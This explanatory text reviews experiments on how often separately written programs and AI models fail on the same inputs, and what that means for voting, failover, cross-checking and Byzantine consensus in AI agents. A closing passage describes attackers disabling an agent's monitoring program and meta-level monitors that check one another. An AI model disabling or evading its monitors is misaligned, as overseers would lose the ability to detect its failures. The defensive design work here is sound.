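The difficulty models explain why separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs, but an operator can't use them to predict how often this will happen. Researchers have measured how often it happens by collecting several programs written to one specification, running them on the same inputs and comparing each output with a known correct answer. People wrote all the programs in the early experiments, while three studies from 2026 used programs written by AI models.

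### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known experiment, in which 27 students each wrote their own version of the same program for a simplified anti-missile system. Nine studied at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program receives radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

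Each program first had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson used different inputs for each program, so that the test wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been run on several million. Each program produced 241 results per input, most of them intermediate. A program failed on an input if any of its results differed from the reference program's or if it hit an error such as taking the square root of a negative number.

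Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that if failures were independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

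The total of 1,255 counts each input once, however many programs failed on it. In the same published data, the average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.4 if failures had been independent. Assuming independence would have overstated the value of a second program by a factor of about 36. A second program was still worth having, because the average program failed on 702 inputs, about 54 times as many as the average pair.

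Some pairs were much better than others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. These four programs from Irvine would have made very different spares for it:

| Spare for version 8 | Failures in a million inputs | Failures on version 8's 323 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 |
| Version 26 | 883 | 110 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 |
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 |

Version 8 gave the wrong answer on 323 inputs. Version 20 would have been useless as a replacement on those inputs, although its author studied on the other side of the country from version 8's author and it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. Version 22 was the least reliable program in the experiment, but it would have given the right answer on 287 of the 323.

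Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. However, programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. In another case, programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

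Programs with different faults can also fail together. *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the faults in more detail and reports apparently unrelated mistakes that caused correlated failures. It attributes these failures to special cases among the inputs that are difficult to handle in several parts of the solution. For example, two programmers can mishandle the same unusual arrangement of points, one when calculating an angle and the other when fitting a circle.

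Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had revised after another team found ambiguities in an earlier experiment. They were cautious about generalizing from programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written by students, most of whom had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. But the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

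### The dispute over programming methods

Algirdas Avižienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested their method properly. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one. The reply is partisan, but its quotations make the disagreement fairly clear.

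The critics argued that N-version programming is a strict development process, and that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise with too little testing. A stricter process, they said, would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical. Eleven more faults were found afterwards, again with one identical pair.

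Knight and Leveson replied that the number of identical faults is a poor measure of how often programs fail together, as the faults in their own experiment illustrate. The UCLA team published no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether its programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA programs were hardly diverse. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and the order of some calculations, partly so that the system could compare intermediate results. Knight and Leveson's six-page specification described only what the program should do.

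A NASA-led experiment offers a better comparison, because it used a development method close to UCLA's and did measure failures. Its 20 programs failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, while votes among three of them failed on 0.02%, so voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 30. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for votes would have been about 0.01% or less. The NASA team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

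In an earlier UCLA experiment, by contrast, voting helped little. The average program failed on 27% of inputs and the average vote of three on 20%. The inputs may have been unusually hard, but the result can be explained without any tendency for the programs to fail together. If three programs each failed independently on 27% of inputs, at least two of them would fail on about 18% of inputs. This weakens one of Avižienis's arguments for diversity, that developers might save money by combining programs that had not gone through verification testing, because voting helps little when programs are this unreliable, however diverse they are.

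The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if most of the programs give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, because a system without a majority cannot produce an output when it needs to. Joseph's definition suits the invoice agent, which can refer a three-way disagreement to the clerk, while Knight and Leveson's suits an interceptor that has to launch within seconds.

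The evidence is mixed on whether testing removes the faults that diverse programs share. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes system tests of 20 programs that revealed 61 faults, seven of which were common to several programs. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would easily have found them. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification had caused both. This supports the critics' view that careful testing removes many shared faults. Knight and Leveson, however, cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that testers may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

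The most favourable later result comes from a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk. Lyu had been one of the critics. As Almeida and colleagues summarise it, better training for programmers, a stable specification and a cleaner development process drastically reduced the number of coincident failures. The critics were probably right that 1,255 coincident failures were not inevitable. But reducing coincident failures doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones independent, and Knight and Leveson claimed only to have disproved independence for one program.

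### The same task for AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting code. They gave the original specification to 23 models, each running in one of five agent systems, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. The models ranged from Google's Gemini 2.5 series to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Newer models have since surpassed all of these.

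Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-input acceptance test. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs.

| | 27 students, 1986 | 48 AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million, average program | 702 | 387 |
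| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 126 | 115 |
| Failures per million, average vote of three | About 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

Neither paper gives the figures in the last row. They are approximations, calculated as three times the average pair's expected number of joint failures. For the AI programs, this is 3 × 115.36 ÷ 1,128, because 48 programs form 1,128 pairs. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the students' programs failed at least once, but the original data show 21.)

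The results of voting suggest that the AI programs were further from independence than the students' programs. A vote among three students' programs failed about 19 times less often than one program, but a vote among three AI programs failed only three times less often. However, the AI programs had only 3.7 times as many coincident failures as expected under independence, compared with about ten times for the students' programs.

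Many of the AI programs failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and their totals are exactly what would result if 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared failures on a different ten. Any group with at least two of the 18, which is 31% of the groups, would fail on all 419. Another 68% never failed. No group had the average of 131 failures, and an operator who installed three of these programs would mostly have got either no failures or 419.

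Much of the measured benefit also came from outvoting one bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for 218 of the average 387 failures per program. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for a vote. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. A longer acceptance test could have achieved much of the same gain, because a program that fails on 1% of inputs has only about a 12% chance of passing 200 tests and would almost never pass 1,000.

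A longer test would have helped less with the shared error. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing all 200 random tests, and about a two-thirds chance of passing 1,000.

Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost in a straight line. A circle with a radius of 5 contains them, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

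Writing the programs in different languages did little to prevent them from failing on the same inputs, because a wrong idea about geometry produces the same wrong answers in Pascal as in Rust. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of the 146 in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 from different agent systems.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity seems to explain some smaller errors, such as a choice between two ways of comparing angles that are equivalent except for rounding. The circumcircle error looks more like a plain mistake. Naming the smallest enclosing circle in the specification might have prevented it, but would also have shown every programmer how to solve the problem.

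None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. But Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of model and language, so the experiment can't show whether Codex would avoid the error every time or whether the other agents would repeat it.

### Voting on 224 contest problems

A single task can't show whether the error its programs share is typical, so Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS (120B), Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2. For each problem, every model wrote programs in five languages and in response to three styles of prompt. These asked directly for a solution, for step-by-step reasoning, or for an unconventional approach.

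The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 tests of extreme or unusual inputs. They counted a program or a vote as successful on a problem only if it passed every test. The average program had a success rate of 0.88. Voting raised it to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five.

To judge this gain, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have helped if the same programs had failed independently. Votes of three achieved 43% of that possible gain and votes of five achieved 44%. The result depended mainly on which models had written the programs:

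| What the programs in a vote of three had in common | Share of the possible gain if the same | If different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

With five programs from one model, the share fell to 24%, so asking a model for an unconventional solution is a poor substitute for using a different model.

This measure makes voting look better than a comparison of failure rates does. Knight and Leveson's votes would score about 95% on it, since voting removed about 665 of the 701 failures per million inputs that it would have removed if the programs had failed independently. Yet those votes failed more than 30 times as often as votes among independent programs would have. A share of 43% is low by comparison, although the two figures aren't strictly equivalent because Nogueira and colleagues scored whole problems instead of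 single inputs.

Stronger models tended to share fewer failures with other models. Failures of GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini-2.0-flash overlapped least, and votes among their programs achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But when a strong model failed, several of its own programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Among pairs of faulty programs, 66% failed together significantly more often than chance would explain on ordinary tests, and 72% did on unusual inputs.

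Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. One problem required working out how values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs they examined for this problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used totals such as the size of the grid and ignored where the values were. An operator who sees two components fail on different tests in a small set may therefore overestimate their diversity, because both could still fail on the same invoice.

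The study may understate how well the best current models would do, because it left out the largest ones. Nogueira and colleagues also removed problems that most programs solved and problems that most programs failed, so the remaining ones were likely to reveal differences between programs. Programs would fail less often on easier tasks, but the experiment doesn't show what share of those failures would overlap.

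### Pairing human and AI programs

If two AI programs share so many errors, an AI program might be better paired with one written by a person. Almeida and colleagues tested this by comparing AI programs with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were in common use.

Van der Meulen and Revilla had already used tens of thousands of programs from this kind of source to measure how often pairs fail together. Van der Meulen lists low cost and high statistical power among the approach's advantages. Its disadvantages include a lack of experimental control and self-selected participants. Almeida and colleagues kept only the first valid program by each author in each language, which left 15,295, 2,840 and 935 programs for their three tasks. As in the earlier work, the human-written programs shared more failures than they would have if they failed independently.

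The tasks were small mathematical problems. For "3n+1", programs had to find the longest of the number sequences that start between two given integers. For "Factovisors", they had to determine whether one number divides the factorial of another, and for "Factors and Factorials", they had to find the prime factors of a factorial. Almeida and colleagues assumed that a pair fails only if both programs do, and calculated how many times less often the average pair failed than the average program. To compare groups at the same reliability, they removed the least reliable programs from each group until the remaining programs had a given average failure rate.

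| Task and average failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, one in 10,000 | 168 times better | 3,345 times | 6,342 times | 10,000 times |
| Factovisors, one in 100,000 | 212 times better | 119 times | 407 times | 100,000 times |

Mixed pairs did best in both cases, but their failures were close to independent only on 3n+1. On Factovisors they failed together about 250 times as often as independent programs would have. Neither human pairs nor AI pairs consistently did better. On Factors and Factorials, at a failure rate of one in 100,000, two human programs were 2,093 times better than a single one, while two AI programs were 1,206 times better.

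In some of the 3n+1 groups, mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller's model allows for this negative correlation, which Almeida and colleagues describe as rare.

The largest improvement figures need careful interpretation, because removing unreliable programs leaves groups that consist mostly of perfect ones. On 3n+1, for instance, Almeida and colleagues report that pairs of human-written programs were about 1,900 times better than single programs at an average failure rate of one in ten million. The test set has 5,000 inputs, so any imperfect program fails on at least one in 5,000, and the average can be that low only if no more than one program in 2,000 is imperfect. Even if all the imperfect programs failed on exactly the same inputs, a random pair would be about 2,000 times better than one program, because the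 second program would almost certainly be perfect. The 1,900-fold improvement is therefore not evidence of diversity.

On the 3n+1 problem, at a failure rate of one in 100,000, pairing human programs with weak programs from openly downloadable models appeared to improve reliability by a factor of more than 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive and attribute almost all of the pair's reliability to the human program.

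The benefit looks much smaller without this selection. In a separate test, Almeida and colleagues paired human programs with all the valid programs from AI models whose randomness they could adjust. The improvement was a factor of about 2.3 on 3n+1, 8.2 on Factors and Factorials, and 15.2 on Factovisors. An operator who can't tell in advance which programs are nearly perfect should expect an improvement closer to these figures.

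On 3n+1, people's programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs, while programs from commercial AI models failed on those inputs only about 2.5% of the time. The test set pairs every first number from 1 to 100 with every second number from 1 to 50, and the larger number comes first in exactly 3,725 of these pairs. Many programmers had probably assumed that the smaller number would always come first. Like the invoice agent's month-first rule, this is an assumption about the order of two numbers that developers can easily make independently.

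AI models may have avoided the trap because their training data included solutions and discussions of such contest problems, which Almeida and colleagues acknowledge have long been available online. The models are unlikely to have this advantage with a company's own invoice rules.

The AI models had their own shared weakness on Factors and Factorials, where programs from commercial models failed more than 20% of the time on 98 of the 99 inputs. Almeida and colleagues suggest that these programs didn't print the answer in exactly the required format. Programs written by people mostly did, which made them useful to combine with the AI ones.

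Using different languages helped more here than in Ron and colleagues' experiment, probably because the tasks produced different faults. Changing the language can affect how a program handles large numbers or text, but it doesn't correct a programmer's mistaken idea about circles. Pairs of human-written programs in C and C++, which are closely related, gained little over pairs in one language. Pairs that combined C++ with Java or Pascal gained more.

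More randomness in the models' output made pairs of AI programs somewhat more diverse, but it also produced more broken programs. On Factovisors, the number of valid programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest randomness setting to 1,964 at the highest. The added randomness did not change the benefit of pairing an AI program with a human one.

### What the test conditions leave open

All these researchers could count joint failures because they had correct answers to compare with. Operators usually have no such answers, which is one reason to want two programs. Knight and Leveson describe a common argument that developers can test two versions cheaply by running both on huge numbers of inputs and investigating only disagreements. This method, like any comparison of outputs, misses errors that both versions share. They also mention two earlier experiments in which researchers treated agreement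 between versions as proof of correctness and so could easily have missed shared errors.

Even a reference answer depends on someone's reading of the specification. Ron and colleagues wrote their own reference program and checked it with 82 tests. Where the specification was ambiguous, they counted an AI program as failing if it chose a reading different from theirs. This affects few of their results, but such ambiguities may be common in a business application. For example, two date readers might interpret "payment within one month" differently, and neither the developers nor the test data would settle which was right.

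The programs were also small. Knight and Leveson point out that many faults in large systems occur in the connections between components, which their experiment couldn't include. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for diversity because they are self-contained and precisely worded, and that diversity would help less in real software. That is plausible for faults that come from ambiguity, but less obvious for faults in the connections, since two components from different suppliers may work with the rest of an agent in quite different ways.

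The newer studies don't yet show whether better models will share fewer failures. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, stronger models had more distinctive failures. In Ron and colleagues' study, more than half of the programs were perfect, but most of the faulty ones failed on the same 419 inputs. Better models will probably write perfect programs more often, but the value of a spare depends mainly on whether the remaining faults are shared.

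Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the level of reliability life-critical software needs. Knight and Leveson give the usual figure for critical aircraft systems as at most one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion inputs would take billions of correct results in a row.

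The operator of an invoice agent can run a small version of these experiments. Suppose the operator tests two date readers on the same 300 invoices with known dates, and each misreads three. If the readers failed independently, the chance that at least one invoice would defeat both is about 3%, so a single joint failure would be a strong sign that they share a weakness. Finding no joint failures would be much weaker evidence that they don't, because a pair that fails together on one invoice in 200 still has about a 22% chance of getting through 300 invoices without a joint failure. The operator would learn more by adding invoices of the kinds that are hard for both readers.

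## Replacing one AI model with another

The invoice agent's date reader follows a fixed rule, but a language model plans the agent's work, and it can also fail. Suppose the model mistakes a credit note, which records money the supplier owes, for an invoice and pays it. The operator could add other models in three ways. In failover, a second model takes over a task after the first has failed. In voting, several models do every task and the agent uses the most common answer. In cross-checking, one model does the task and another reviews the result before the agent acts on it.

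Each use depends on a different kind of overlap between the models' errors. Suppose the first model gets ten of a hundred documents wrong. The second also gets six of those ten wrong, and on four of them it gives the same wrong answer as the first.

| Use | Effect on the first model's ten errors | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Failover | Corrects four, if something else detects the failures | How often the second model fails where the first has failed |
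| Voting with a third model | Can't correct the four shared answers, whatever the third model says | How often most of the models give the same wrong answer |
| Cross-checking by comparing answers | Reveals six and misses four | How often both models give the same wrong answer |

### Failing over to a second model

If the first model fails because its provider's service is down, almost any model that runs elsewhere can replace it. If it fails because it can't do the task, the replacement has to succeed on tasks that the first model tends to fail.

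*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in October 2025 on 500 everyday calculations, such as finding the balance of a savings account after 18 months. The models got between 45% and 63% right. The correlation between two models' success on the same tasks ranged from 0.38 to 0.65 across the pairs, where 0 would mean that they failed independently and 1 that they failed on exactly the same tasks.

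Combining these correlations with each model's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how well one would have worked as a spare for another:

| First model | Spare | Correlation | Spare's accuracy on all tasks | Spare's accuracy where the first model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.65 | 52% | About 23% |
| ChatGPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 63% | About 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ChatGPT-5 | 0.38 | 49% | About 25% |

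Even the spare in the second row would have lost more than a quarter of its usual accuracy. About two thirds of all the errors were slips in arithmetic or rounding, so for many of these tasks a calculator would have been a better spare than any of the models. (Four of the paper's seven authors work for Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied the correct answers.)

### Switching models or retrying the same one

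Retrying the first model may cost no more than calling a second one, so switching is only worthwhile if it fixes more failures for the same money. Suppose a model solves the easier half of its tasks 90% of the time and the harder half 10% of the time. Its first attempts succeed on 50% of tasks. Of the tasks it fails, 90% are from the harder half, so a retry succeeds only 18% of the time. An equally good second model would solve 50% of these failures if the half it finds hard were unrelated to the first model's, but only 18%, the same as a retry, if both models found the same half hard.

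*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) similarly argues that when a single model can try several approaches, a failure is evidence about which one to abandon. *The Retry Tax* (2026) measures the cost of retrying when nothing changes between attempts, using existing records of agents that fixed software bugs or served airline and telecom customers. In three sets of runs, allowing four attempts raised the cost per completed task by 24% to 90%, as one would expect if mostly hard tasks remain after the first attempt.

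Few studies seem to have directly compared switching models with retrying the same one on failed agent runs at equal cost, though several come close. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examines retrying with the same model at its highest reasoning setting. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) describes a system that hands an unfinished task to a stronger model, and notes that the stronger model may be unable to complete it. Even when the stronger model succeeds, the gain may come from its greater ability, for which an operator usually pays more, rather than from its different weaknesses.

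A fair comparison would also start both models from a clean state. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models often repeat a failed call once the conversation contains it. With four possible actions, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. A retry that keeps the conversation therefore starts at a disadvantage, and a replacement model given the same conversation might too. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) examines this carry-over between models.

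An operator could use failures already in the logs to run the missing test of whether switching models repairs more failures than blind retries. For example, the operator could give the banking tasks that Qwen3.7-max failed in Zhao and colleagues' experiment to a different model, starting each task from the beginning with the same budget as the blind retries.

### When the vote misses an answer that one model has

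*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices between the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. These percentages leave out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, so they can't show how often a replacement model would also fail.

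More accurate models shared more of their errors. On Helm, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their errors matched about 13.5 percentage points more often than those of two average models. Errors from two models made by the same company matched only about 2 points more often than those from different companies on Helm, but nearly 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Part of the effect of accuracy may come from the questions. For example, if the answer key is wrong, all the models that know the right answer are marked wrong and agree with each other.

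In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested how well voting works when models share errors. They gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 models | 98.4% |

Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote failed on 48 questions. On 43 of these, at least one model had the right answer and could have been used instead, but the vote had no rule for identifying that model.

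Majority voting did worse than the best of the 15 models but better than 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help, but it could help an operator who doesn't know which model is best for the task. The 98.4% figure exaggerates what the models collectively know, because if 15 programs each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

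Choosing the correct answer among several requires evidence other than the models' votes, such as the text of the law. Some of the hardest questions were about a document that the models hadn't received, or a court ruling issued after their training. Supplying the document would be a repair, and it would probably help more than adding a sixteenth model.

Models' forecasts seem to overlap even more, but the usual measure, the correlation between their errors, can mislead. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models, so even two programs that picked probabilities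 at random would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half of the events happened.

All three models overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared weakness. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points. These models are several generations old, but an operator could check newer ones for the same bias.

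### Having one model check another

Kim and colleagues also tested a simple form of cross-checking. They used each company's most accurate model on Helm as a judge, which counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted shared errors as correct. This overrating was often worse for models from the judge's own company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

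A checker therefore both misses errors and raises false alarms. In the example at the start, suppose the second model also makes ten errors in a hundred, including the six on documents that the first model got wrong. If the agent refers every disagreement to a clerk, the clerk reviews ten documents and finds six of the first model's errors. The other four reviews are false alarms, and the first model's remaining four errors get through because both models give the same wrong answer.

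The judges in this test compared only multiple-choice answers. A model that reads the first model's reasoning, or looks up the original documents, might catch an error it would have made itself. For example, a checker that reads only the planning model's summary of the credit note has little chance of noticing the mistake, but even a copy of the same model has a much better chance if it also sees the supplier's account.

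### Choosing a model that complements the first

The most direct way to choose a failover model is to collect tasks that the first model has failed, give them to each candidate and pick the one that solves the most per dollar. This requires known correct answers and enough failures to tell the candidates apart.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so choosing a replacement from another company is a poor substitute for testing whether its errors differ from the original's. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

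Choosing models for a vote is harder, because the value of each model depends on the others. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) start with the most accurate model, then repeatedly add the one whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer beyond what the models already chosen provide. They estimate this information from questions with known answers. They also replace majority voting with a learned rule that picks the answer most likely to be correct for each pattern of responses.

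They tested the method on true-or-false versions of questions from MedMCQA, a medical benchmark, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

| | Error rate, MedMCQA (five models) | Error rate, MMLU (six models) |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model alone, in one run | 16.9% | 15.0% |
| The most accurate models together | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Models chosen for the information they add | 16.3% | 14.1% |

Combining the most accurate models was hardly better than using the best one alone. On the medical questions, four of the five most accurate models were from OpenAI, and models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families. The information method selected models from four companies. A third method, which put more weight on avoiding overlap, selected much weaker models and had an error rate of about 17.3%.

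Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how far voting could ever go. In their model, whether an AI model gets a question wrong depends on a difficulty that all the models share and on noise specific to each one. The correlation ρ measures the shared part. If every model has the same accuracy α and every pair the same correlation, adding models can't reduce the error rate below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

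where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This floor is the probability that a question is so hard that an average of more than half of the models would get it wrong. The average correlation on the medical questions was 0.55. With models that are right 80% of the time, the error rate then never falls below about 13%, however many of them vote. On film reviews the correlation was 0.90, so models with an error rate of 6% could only reach about 5%.

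This method chooses models for a vote, and its choices may not be good replacements for a model that fails. On the medical questions, it picked GPT-5-chat first and GPT-4.1 second, both from the same company. The method scores a model on all questions, not only those the first model got wrong.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict models' shared failures without using an answer key. They collected responses by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They used a compression program to measure how many patterns two models' texts shared, since similar texts take up less space when compressed together. To correct for similarity that comes only from using the same characters, they repeated the measurement after shuffling the bytes of each text. The method is meant to detect differences in how the models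 produce text, but it uses only their outputs.

Models that shared fewer patterns were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. A measure of shared failure, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 in the most similar group of model pairs to 0.086 in the least similar. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Similarity of meaning between the texts predicted almost nothing by itself. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing models with fewer shared patterns improves a vote. For now, an operator could compare shared patterns to narrow down a long list of candidates before testing them on real failures.

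### Byzantine fault tolerance for AI modules

A Byzantine fault is one that can make a component do anything, including send different messages to different parts of the system. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several AI modules in parallel and using a method from distributed computing to make them agree on each action. In the version they describe in most detail, this works as follows:

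1. All modules receive the same input, and one of them, the leader, proposes an action to the others.
2. The modules tell each other which proposal they received and whether they accept it.
3. A module that has heard of enough acceptances of the same proposal announces that it is ready to commit.
4. Once enough modules have announced this, the system carries out the action. If the leader can't get agreement, another module takes its place.

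To tolerate *f* faulty modules, the system needs at least 3*f* + 1 modules, of which 2*f* + 1 must agree. With four modules, for example, three must agree and one can be faulty. Any two groups of three share at least two modules, and at least one of these works correctly. Since that module won't approve two conflicting actions, the system can't either. A majority vote needs only 2*f* + 1 modules, but it relies on a trusted adjudicator that collects every answer itself.

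The method ensures that the working modules settle on one action, but that action may still be wrong. deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car in which four modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag and a fifth identifies it as a person. The car drives on, which is right if the fifth module is faulty. If the object is a person, the other four share an error and have outvoted the only correct module.

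deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if one fault affects more than *f* modules. To prevent this, they recommend modules with different designs, training data and suppliers. They report no experiments, but Manrique and colleagues' results allow a rough test. A system of 15 modules can tolerate four faulty ones. On 27 of the 305 legal questions, about one in 11, at least 12 of the 15 models were wrong. If each model had failed independently on a quarter of the questions, this would have happened on fewer than one question in 50,000.

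The 15 models came from 12 developers, so using different suppliers did not prevent models from failing on the same questions. Some of the 27 questions were unfair because they had flawed wording or required a missing document, but real agents also receive incomplete inputs. The models that answered incorrectly mostly chose the same option, so they would probably often have had enough votes to approve it.

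Another drawback is that the method needs four modules to tolerate one faulty module. deVadoss and Artzt suggest requiring unanimity for the most sensitive actions, which would have stopped the car in their example. They also suggest adding a module that works in a completely different way, such as a simple rule-based program. The Space Shuttle had a backup of this kind. Four of its computers ran the same software, and a fifth ran software that another team had written independently.

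For the invoice agent, the different module could be a rule that blocks any payment without a matching unpaid delivery. The operator should give this rule a veto instead of one vote among many. The rule would then stop the agent from paying the credit note even if every language model misclassified the note as an invoice.

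## When the failure is an attack

An attacker can exploit the same faults that cause accidental failures and choose when to trigger them. For a supplier who writes the day first, the invoice agent's date reader causes early payments on 66 dates a year. A dishonest supplier who noticed this could send invoices only on those dates, raising the share paid early from about 18% to 100% with no change to the software.

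Retrying often works after an accidental failure because the conditions that caused it have passed, but an attacker can recreate them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders who discover a security hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. Rolling an agent back to a clean state removes the damage but leaves the hole open.

An attacker can also disable or alter the monitoring program, so that nothing detects the failure.

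### Monitors that check each other

If an agent has only one meta-level, nothing checks that level. Another meta-level above it would need its own monitor, and so on without end. Kennedy avoids this by placing meta-levels side by side, so that each monitors the others as well as the object level. They have to run at the same time, because if each ran only when the previous one handed over control, an attack that stopped the object level could stop every monitor too.

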